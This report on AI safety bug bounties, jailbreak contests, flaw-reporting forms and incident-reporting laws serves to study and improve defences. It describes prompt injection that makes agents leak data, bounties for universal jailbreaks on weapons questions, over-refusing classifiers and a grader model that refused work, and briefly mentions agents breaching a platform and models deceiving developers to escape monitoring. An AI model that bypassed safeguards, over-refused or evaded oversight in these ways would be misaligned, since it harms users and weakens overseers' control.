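Labs can find harmful answers that pleased the user by reading highly rated conversations, but this is slow, and people who got forbidden help seldom report it. Labs therefore also pay outsiders to search for such failures. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run bug bounties for their AI products. Under their published terms, all three reward people for showing that an attacker can get something past a safeguard, but none rewards them for showing that a safeguard blocks harmless work.

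### OpenAI's public safety bounty

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for flaws that could cause harm without being security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. The announcement lists three kinds:

- Harmful behavior by agents. The main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that somebody else's agent reads and obeys, so that it leaks the person's data or does something harmful.
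- Leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason.
- Weaknesses in the checks on accounts, such as ways to evade a suspension or to make an account look more trustworthy than it is.

The last item illustrates the imbalance. OpenAI will pay someone who shows that a suspended user can regain access, but a user who can show that the suspension was a mistake has to file an appeal, unpaid.

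To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, a prompt injection must work at least half the time. This makes reports easy to check, because an attack that works half the time has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, compared with 59% for one that works a tenth of the time. But the rule is a poor guide to danger, because the weaker attack would still succeed about 1,000 times if 10,000 people's agents read the planted text. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high. It also quotes OpenAI's detailed rules, which accept less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke, so the threshold may be less strict in practice than the announcement suggests.

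OpenAI's safety bounty had a top reward of $7,500 at launch, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a report had to describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps for dealing with it. OpenAI's bounty for ordinary security flaws pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional finding, about 23 times as much, after a November increase reported in Pogorelec's (2026) *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

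The essay counted six rewards that OpenAI had paid for safety reports by the middle of 2026. The average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum payout. The essay dates the program's start to July 2025, so OpenAI may have run it for eight months before announcing it. OpenAI's security program rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The safety program may have paid so few rewards because serious flaws are rare, few people are looking, or OpenAI judges reports strictly. The essay favors the first explanation but notes that outsiders can't check it, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or why.

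General jailbreaks are out of scope, as are policy bypasses without demonstrable harm, such as getting the model to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes another limit from the rules, which is that OpenAI pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A complaint that a classifier is too strict would probably count as such a request, even if it included a specific blocked conversation. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A refusal to answer an urgent medical question might conceivably qualify, but a false flag on a video downloader almost certainly wouldn't.

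### The private biology bounty

OpenAI keeps its search for dangerous jailbreaks private. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (August 2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 top prize but cut the list to five questions. The 2026 program required the prompt to work in a new conversation in the Codex desktop app without triggering moderation.

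In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The higher reward applied immediately to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, though GPT-5.5 was in scope only through July 27. OpenAI planned to add later models. It can also pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the GPT-5.5 terms, the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding, and the researcher's communications with OpenAI.

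Success is easy to define here because OpenAI chooses the questions in advance, so nobody has to argue afterward about whether the model should have answered them.

### Google's reasons for excluding content problems

Google announced separate bounty rules for its AI products in October 2025. The largest base reward, $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise it to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

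Google's AI bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, alignment problems, and prompt injections by themselves, although the damage a prompt injection does may qualify. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that the bounty exists to attract reports of security and abuse problems and to provide "timely, valuable rewards" for them. Google still wants reports of bad answers, but through the feedback button in the product.

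Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, gave a more technical reason. In-product feedback includes details that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior, such as the user's context and the model version. The fix is usually long-term training of the whole model.

The point about details is sound, as the Claude Code and Codex reports without request IDs showed, but it supports attaching the feedback record to a bounty report, which a form could easily require. The point about training is weaker because Google could decide within days whether a report is valid and pay for it then, even if retraining takes months.

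Under Google's rule, a researcher's carefully tested report also goes into the same channel as millions of quick ratings. The researcher may supply better data that way, but doesn't get the payment or the decision on the report that a bounty would have brought.

### Anthropic's classifier bounties

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safety system it had not yet released. Participants had to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the result of that bounty and of a public demonstration in February 2025, which used eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a second generation of classifiers and the tests Anthropic ran on them.

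| | First bounty, on a prototype | Public demonstration | Tests of the second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 | Not reported |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours | Over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case | None |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 | Not reported |
| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | Not reported | 0.05% of harmless requests |

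The total for the first bounty and the 44% figure come from the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Since nobody found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic must have paid the $95,000 for lesser results.

The prototype's success means little without the bottom row, because a filter that refused everything would withstand any number of hours of attack, and this one refused nearly half of what people asked. Anthropic published both numbers and then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in its sample of 5,000, an increase too small to rule out chance. The second generation's 0.05% is much firmer evidence because it comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

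The participants attacked the filter, and Anthropic measured these refusal rates separately, on other people's conversations. A bounty can therefore lead a lab to tighten a classifier without showing how many more refusals ordinary users will get.

The public demonstration had its own over-refusal problem. Anthropic used Claude to grade the answers, and Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. In most cases, participants ran the grader again. Anthropic found the problem by reviewing the grader's records, and regraded the submissions of two people who had passed every question but the last.

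Anthropic has since raised its rewards. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000, and when that round ended it moved participants to a continuing program for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). By mid-2026 the maximum was $35,000, according to the forum essay, and participants needed an invitation or a successful application and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### Whether anyone pays for proof of over-blocking

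The essay compares all three companies' programs in detail and mentions no reward for reporting over-refusal at any of them. Its long list of proposed improvements doesn't include one either. Outside contests have the same emphasis. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

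Bounties can cover failures that aren't security holes. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, lists earlier programs that looked for bias, including Twitter's bounty for bias in how it cropped photographs, such as bias by skin color, and a bounty for bias against queer people run by the group Queer in AI. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) surveys such programs. A bounty could also cover harmless requests that a classifier blocks, which aren't security holes either.

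Anthropic has come closest to paying for evidence of over-refusal, though not through a bounty. It paid a contractor to write harmless requests and trained its first classifiers partly on them, to reduce mistaken blocks. The requests did not come from people whose own work had been blocked.

Bounties pay only people who find something the classifiers failed to block, so a lab guided only by bounty reports would make its classifiers too strict. The earlier arithmetic showed the opposite risk for a lab guided only by complaints, which would loosen its classifiers too far.

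### The case against paying

Universal jailbreaks are rare enough that a lab can afford to pay $50,000 for one, but wrong blocks are common. If a lab handles 10 million harmless requests a month, as in the earlier invented example, its classifiers would block 5,000 of them even at the second generation's rate of 0.05%. At $250 each, the lab would owe $1.25 million a month, mostly for faults it already knew about.

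Submissions would also be easy to produce. Ordinary bounties already get more reports than they can comfortably check. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes a surge of AI-assisted reports, many of them poor or about bugs that can't be exploited. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for people who triage bugs in Google's browser project, warns of individual reporters who file dozens in a day. The *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) of Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues asked for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, received 295 submissions in five weeks and rewarded nine. Finding a false positive takes less skill than preparing any of these reports. Somebody could have a model write thousands of innocent requests, run them all, and send in whatever the classifier blocked.

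Unlike many AI-written security reports, those submissions would describe real errors. But the lab could run the same search itself for less money.

The hardest objection to a bounty for over-refusal is that the lab would have to decide whether each refused request was allowed under its policy. A jailbreak bounty starts from questions the lab has already declared forbidden, while a report of over-refusal would bring a request the lab has never considered. The decision is easy for a web calculator, but for an authorized security test it depends on a permission the lab may be unable to verify, and for a digital wargame it depends on who holds the copyright. Some blocks also fall within the safety margin that Anthropic deliberately keeps around dangerous subjects. If Anthropic paid for reports of those blocks, it would be paying people to report its own decisions, and if it rejected the reports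 with reasons, it would show attackers where the margin ends.

Paying reporters would also make them less reliable, because they would have a reason to write harmless requests that look as dangerous as possible. A classifier retrained on many of these could learn to let through real attacks that resemble them.

### The case for paying, and a possible trial

The main benefit would be reliable labels, since a lab often can't tell which of its flagged conversations were harmless. Anthropic writes that targeted examples could teach its classifiers exactly where the boundary lies. A contractor inventing harmless chemistry questions might not think of the booking site and its password list, but the site's developer already has that example, along with the files and the explanation.

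At present she has little reason to hand it over, and a payment would give her one. Payments would also make the number of reports even less useful as a measure of the error rate, but the lab would be paying for the reports' content.

Most of the objections are to paying for every case, which a lab could avoid. It could run the bounty for a month and publish a list of plainly permitted tasks beforehand, as it picks forbidden questions for a jailbreak bounty. It could pay only for the first report of each cause, and only for conversations that arose in ordinary work before the bounty opened, which it could confirm from its logs. That would exclude machine-generated requests and most attempts to word harmless requests to look harmful. At $250 each, the $95,000 that Anthropic spent on its first classifier bounty would buy 380 examples.

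The lab could then test whether the examples were worth the money. It would retrain one copy of the classifier on half of them and another on harmless requests that a contractor wrote for the same price. The better copy would wrongly block fewer of the remaining examples while still catching as many forbidden requests. If the contractor's requests worked as well, the lab would have no reason to repeat the bounty. No lab has published such a comparison, and it would cost little compared with what these companies already spend on finding leaks.

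### What reporters get from a bounty

Bounties handle individual reports better than most open trackers do, starting with how the reports are written. Google requires reporters to verify the problem themselves and explain the threat in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. OpenAI's security program multiplies the reward for a high-quality report, because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows engineers when it occurs. The Claude Code tracker also asks for details, but the only penalty for leaving them out is that the issue may be closed.

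Reporters can also expect an answer. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days. On the Claude Code tracker, an issue's author had three days to object before a script closed it as a duplicate. In the first days after OpenAI's security bounty opened in April 2023, it accepted or rejected reports within two hours on average, according to Fortune (2023), but it had confirmed only 14 flaws by then.

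Bug bounty programs also have an identifiable team or panel that decides on each report. OpenAI assigns safety reports to its Safety and Security Bug Bounty teams, which can transfer a report filed with the wrong program. Google has a single panel that reviews each report under both its security and abuse rules and pays the higher reward. By contrast, Anthropic's support staff had no way to pass customers' reports of the "HERMES.md" billing error to engineering, and a script on its issue tracker closes issues that seem to be about another product.

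These advantages depend partly on limiting the number of participants. Anthropic restricted its May 2025 bounty to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback, which isn't possible on a public tracker that receives 2,000 new issues a week. A lab could still use a bounty's report form, and give a decision on each report, for the small share of issues that describe a suspected safety error. A two-line reply saying that the lab had found the request in its logs and judged the flag to be correct would require no prize money, and would give the reporter more information than closing the issue as "inactive for too long".

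### What outsiders cannot learn

The biology bounties have an obvious reason for secrecy, since a prompt that unlocks weapons advice remains dangerous until every affected model is fixed. But OpenAI's agreement also bars researchers from publishing why the company rejected their reports, so other researchers can't judge whether it applies its rules fairly and may repeat work that has already failed.

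Nondisclosure agreements may hurt other labs more, because a weakness in one company's safeguards may also exist in another's, and a researcher who has signed an agreement with the first company can't warn the second.

When someone reports an ordinary software vulnerability, OpenAI keeps it confidential while working on a fix, then agrees on a disclosure date, credits the finder if asked, and in some cases adds an entry to CVE, the public list of known software flaws. The policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behavior, and OpenAI generally doesn't create CVE entries for flaws on its servers, where the classifiers run. A researcher could therefore get a classifier fixed without leaving any public record that it had been wrong.

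Labs can publish a lot without giving away a working attack. After its public demonstration, Anthropic reported the hours spent, the prizes, the winners' names, the general kinds of strategy that worked and its grader's mistakes. Turtayev and colleagues went further and released the submissions they received, including rejected ones. This was safer for examples of misbehaving agents than it would be for weapons questions.

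Reports of over-refusal would need less secrecy than either. The requests are harmless, so the main thing to protect is the reporter's code, and a lab could ask for a version with the private parts removed. Publishing thousands of these requests would help attackers map a classifier's boundary, but a few hundred varied examples would reveal much less. Other labs could run the published requests through their own classifiers to see how many are blocked.

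## A standard flaw report and its trial at DEF CON

Each lab has its own form for reports of wrongly blocked requests, and a common format would make these reports much easier for labs to share. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarized work they had done with 32 co-authors, including people at Google and Microsoft. They proposed a standard report for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a center that would send each report to every company it concerned.

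They wanted a center because the same flaw often appears in several companies' models, and because one model may be built into many products whose makers are hard to list. The center would forward reports to developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would publish them after a delay, which it could extend while companies worked on a fix. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), it would also keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. Longpre complained there that people either emailed a flaw to the developer and heard nothing more, or shamed the company on social media. A year later, Claude Code's users had both experiences, with the session names and the billing bug.

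### The form, filled in for a wrong block

The fields below come from the 2025 proposal and from *FLARE-AI*, the online form that several of the same researchers later built. The last column shows what the developer of the sports club's booking site might enter after a classifier mistook her password tests for an attack.

| Field | What it lets a triager do | The developer's entry |
|---|---|---|
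| System, version and means of access | Choose the right team and test the same setup | Claude Code, its version and model, bought directly from Anthropic |
| Time and session identifier | Find the conversation in the logs | The minute of the block and the request ID |
| Description | Understand the fault before opening the logs | A cybersecurity flag stopped a change to her own login page |
| Steps to reproduce, with files | Rerun the failure and later check the fix | The request, the password list and the script |
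| Frequency | Tell a pattern from a fluke | Blocked in 8 of 10 runs with the script, 0 of 10 without |
| Policy violated | Decide whether the behavior is a flaw at all | Unclear |
| Harm, and who suffered it | Rank the report against others | Half an hour of a developer's time |
| Severity for one person and for society | Notice small faults that affect many people | Low for her; higher if other sites have the same problem |
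| Plans to publish | Decide how soon to act | None |

The frequency field takes the most work but may be the most useful. If the script made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 2,800 chance of all eight blocks falling in the ten runs that included it, so an engineer who saw that result would know to look at the script.

The first two rows would have helped with many of the reports described earlier. Developers told FLARE-AI's designers that they needed to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, since people use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API and products such as Cursor. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name. FLARE-AI makes the session identifier optional, which keeps the form short but means that some reporters will leave it out. Some developers asked for an automatically generated link so that reporters wouldn't have to look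 for a code.

The policy field works better for reporting a harmful answer than a refusal. FLARE-AI defines a flaw as something that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A harmful answer clearly violates the AI company's policy. But usage policies mostly list what users may not do, and they don't forbid the company from blocking a booking site. The developer could cite Anthropic's advice that everyday programming needs no special approval, but that is at most an implicit policy. FLARE-AI also shows reporters links to the usage policies of the product they selected. In her case, these are the rules that the error message cited against her. FLARE-AI's designers had already renamed the field "Potential policy violations" after an objection that the old label implied wrongdoing by the reporter.

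The form's opening questions also fit her report poorly. They are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last, the form stops the submission and directs them to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The developer would probably answer no to all three. The form would then presumably classify her report as a hazard, meaning something that may lead to an incident, even though the wrong block has already happened and work has been lost.

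A separate category for over-refusals and a field for what the system should have done would solve most of this. Researchers suggested the field during FLARE-AI's consultation. The two severity ratings already work well for over-refusals. The designers separated them after researchers pointed out that sycophancy, for example, can look minor in one conversation but be severe across millions.

### Protection for people who test models

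To fill in the frequency field, the developer has to send 20 requests, and a classifier may flag half of them as attacks. In Codex, these flags count toward the account's record, so she could lose her account by documenting the error properly.

People who test models deliberately face a greater risk. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. Terms of service may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of these bans could cover ordinary testing.

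Longpre and Appel propose a safe harbor. A company publishes rules of engagement, such as doing no harm to real users and protecting their privacy, and promises not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke them. Stanford HAI's description also includes protection against punitive account bans, which matters more to most testers than protection from lawsuits.

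HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard agreement between companies and testers in January to protect AI research. CyberScoop compared it with a US Justice Department policy, then four years old, against prosecuting good-faith security research. The agreement also covers AI safety and unintended behavior, but it helps only where a company adopts it. The company would also have to make sure its automatic systems respect the agreement, since a classifier can't distinguish a registered tester from an attacker unless someone supplies that information.

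### Two days at DEF CON

Several of these researchers had tried out flaw reporting seven months before they published the proposal. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful prompts and answers. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

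Staff of the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether the problem in each report was significant, supported by the evidence, and inconsistent with OLMo's documentation, known as a model card. To succeed, a report had to justify changing the model card. To give participants plenty to challenge, the organizers had made claims no model could meet, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model.

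The judges began with quick checks and read a report closely only if it passed them. They sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. Most often, a participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure without showing a pattern. Participants could discuss a rejection with the judges and improve the report with help from volunteers.

One security engineer first submitted single prompts that got past the filter, and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Participants submitted so many jailbreaks that the judges ended the $50 prize that evening. The engineer objected again, but learned to show systematic failures and won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He won $2,350 in total, almost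 a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 prizes.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn to write good reports, but he had the judges in the same room for two days, while someone who files a GitHub issue may get only an automatic comment.

### Why one bad answer was not enough

In ordinary security work, a single successful break-in proves that a vulnerability exists. A single wrong answer from a language model is weaker evidence of a flaw, because the model's answers vary and its developer may already have acknowledged that some are wrong. McGregor and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented. No attacker was involved, and one such brief isn't enough to tell whether the model was failing at its known rate or had a deeper problem.

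Suppose a model card states that the filter stops 95% of harmful prompts. If that is true, a participant who tries 300 will get about 15 through, so 15 successes don't contradict the claim. But if another participant gets 15 through in only 100 tries, the claim is almost certainly false for prompts of that kind, because a filter that stopped 95% would let 15 or more through only about once in 7,000 such trials. The two participants could submit the same 15 examples, and only the number of attempts would distinguish their reports.

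Unlike public issue trackers, the contest's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide their failed attempts. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match the recorded data.

Defining a flaw against the documentation also spares judges from deciding from scratch how a model should behave. OLMo's model card implied that the model could handle requests for legal advice, but a participant with a background in policy research showed that it readily gave such advice and invented some of it. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice.

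But the model could still give the same advice. McGregor and colleagues expect the new wording to make similar harm much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, since few people read a model card before asking a chatbot a question. A company can also avoid flaws under this definition by promising less. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer unable to judge reports about some use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. Over-refusals would then count as correct refusals, but the people refused would be no better off.

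The definition could still work well for over-refusals if developers made specific promises. Anthropic came close when it said that school biology should now rarely cause a fallback in Fable 5. An outsider could ask the model 200 school biology questions and count the fallbacks, but would have to guess what "rarely" means unless Anthropic published a rate.

### What overloaded the judges

The event drew two hundred reports in two days. The Claude Code tracker receives that many issues in less than a day, but each DEF CON report was a small scientific argument, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging one to peer review. The organizers had planned the event in three months, with four separate pieces of software and no report template, so the judges spent much of their time explaining what a good report looked like.

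Participants also had no tool for labeling each answer as safe or unsafe. They had to describe their judgments in a text box, and the automatic scores that the software provided in place of labels caused more confusion than they resolved. McGregor and colleagues consider a labeling tool the most valuable addition. For over-refusals, participants would label whether the policy allowed the request.

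Many reports were hard to judge because the same answer could be harmful or useful depending on the user's purpose, and a refusal might also have been a mistake. Some content was illegal or taboo in one country and acceptable in another. Judging other reports required expert knowledge, such as whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. The judges could consult specialists, including legal ones, but doubted that this would be enough for a product with a wider range of users.

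Reviewing the participants' reports also revealed a fault in the trial's own setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, the system was supposed to refuse. Instead, it sent the prompt back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow. Participants couldn't have named this cause because they didn't know how the two models were connected.

Most participants tried to get harmful answers, as one would expect at a hacker conference. McGregor and colleagues describe no report of a wrongly refused request, although participants could have filed one against the claim that OLMo supported all common uses. The trial therefore shows that the method can work for under-refusals, but not whether it works for over-refusals.

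### What developers and databases have adopted

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on July 1 and described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A reporter fills in one form and selects the recipients, and the site prepares a report that the recipients' software can read. At launch, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to answering the reports they receive through it.

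FLARE-AI also connects to VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center uses to handle software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts review a report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. This comes close to the coordination center that Longpre and Appel proposed, at least for security flaws, though a classifier that blocks booking sites would probably not qualify as one.

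Developers' policies still concentrate on security. OpenAI invites outsiders to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and has a separate form for harmful content. Transluce, an independent evaluator, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which separates security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, from "behavioral flaws", which cover most problems with how a model acts. Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, in keeping with traditional security practice. FLARE-AI's survey of 12 reporting systems found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

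Companies have also begun to disclose more about their own models' misbehavior. In September, OpenAI published a reporting framework along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* (Antipov, 2026) describes a proposed platform for sharing incidents and near misses across the industry.

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which listed almost 1,700 incidents by September 2026. It collects events that have appeared in the news, so the Opus 4.7 blocks might have qualified, but one developer losing half an hour would not. The database can show what kinds of harm keep recurring, but not how often a classifier is wrong, for the same reason that counts of complaints can't.

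### What the law requires companies to report

California and New York have each passed a law requiring developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives developers 15 days from discovery. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours from when they determine, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Both laws require notice within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

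The two laws define an incident in nearly identical terms. It must involve one of the following:

- Death or injury after someone gained unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or after its developer lost control of it.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one event.
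- A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

Routine errors fall far below the laws' threshold for reporting an incident. Wrongly blocking a request rarely injures anyone. Even if a filter let through instructions for a weapon every day, the company would have no duty to report an incident until harm followed, unless the model was also deceiving its developer. The laws don't require companies to report false-positive rates or how many forbidden requests their models answer.

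The threshold also excludes events that most people would consider serious. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's law by calling for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. It cites a University of Toronto demonstration that AI models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm.

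Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page already links to a confidential portal for doing so. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and New York's law has the same wording. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company that breaks the state's reporting rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

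Both laws require developers to publish a way for people to contact them when they release a new model, but neither requires developers to reply. This minor provision may be the most relevant one for users with ordinary complaints.

High thresholds make sense for a state emergency office, which could do little about a misjudged password list, but they mean that correcting everyday errors remains voluntary.

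### Effort, volume and working attacks

People who report flaws want short forms, but recipients want detailed reports. The 12 systems that FLARE-AI's designers surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields. As a compromise, FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to about 30 in total, with some questions appearing only when earlier answers make them relevant. Zhu and colleagues also argue that a single form saves effort overall, because a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organizations might otherwise need a day or more.

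A standard report form works well for researchers but less well for a user whose work has just stopped, who has only one company to tell and would have to leave the program to do it. Claude Code's /feedback command already attaches the conversation, so Anthropic could get most of a standard report by also asking what the user was trying to do and why the policy allows it. FLARE-AI's designers tested early versions with security researchers reporting real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up triage.

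The second objection is that reports differing only slightly in their prompts could flood the system. Security researchers warned the designers about this and suggested software that detects similar reports. But closing reports because they look similar is risky, since similar complaints can have different causes, as the Claude Code tracker shows. FLARE-AI could also increase the number of reports people receive, because one submission can go to dozens of recipients.

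McGregor and colleagues propose filtering reports by the reporter's track record, as the bounty platform Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. This would have saved the judges time, but the booking site's developer has no track record and may never file a second report. Sorting by evidence, starting with reports whose request ID matches a flag in the logs, would be fairer to people like her.

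The third objection is that a shared system would spread working attacks. Longpre and Appel rely on the center to keep sensitive flaws private until companies have had time to fix them. FLARE-AI's designers acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so their site does not store reports. Reporters can download a report and decide who receives it. Under the design, public databases receive less technical detail than developers do.

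This keeps the details of the attacks private but gives up part of the center's purpose. Unless someone keeps the reports in one place, it is hard to count how many a company received or check how many of the flaws it fixed. FLARE-AI's design lets recipients send status updates to the reporter, which would help if companies used the feature.
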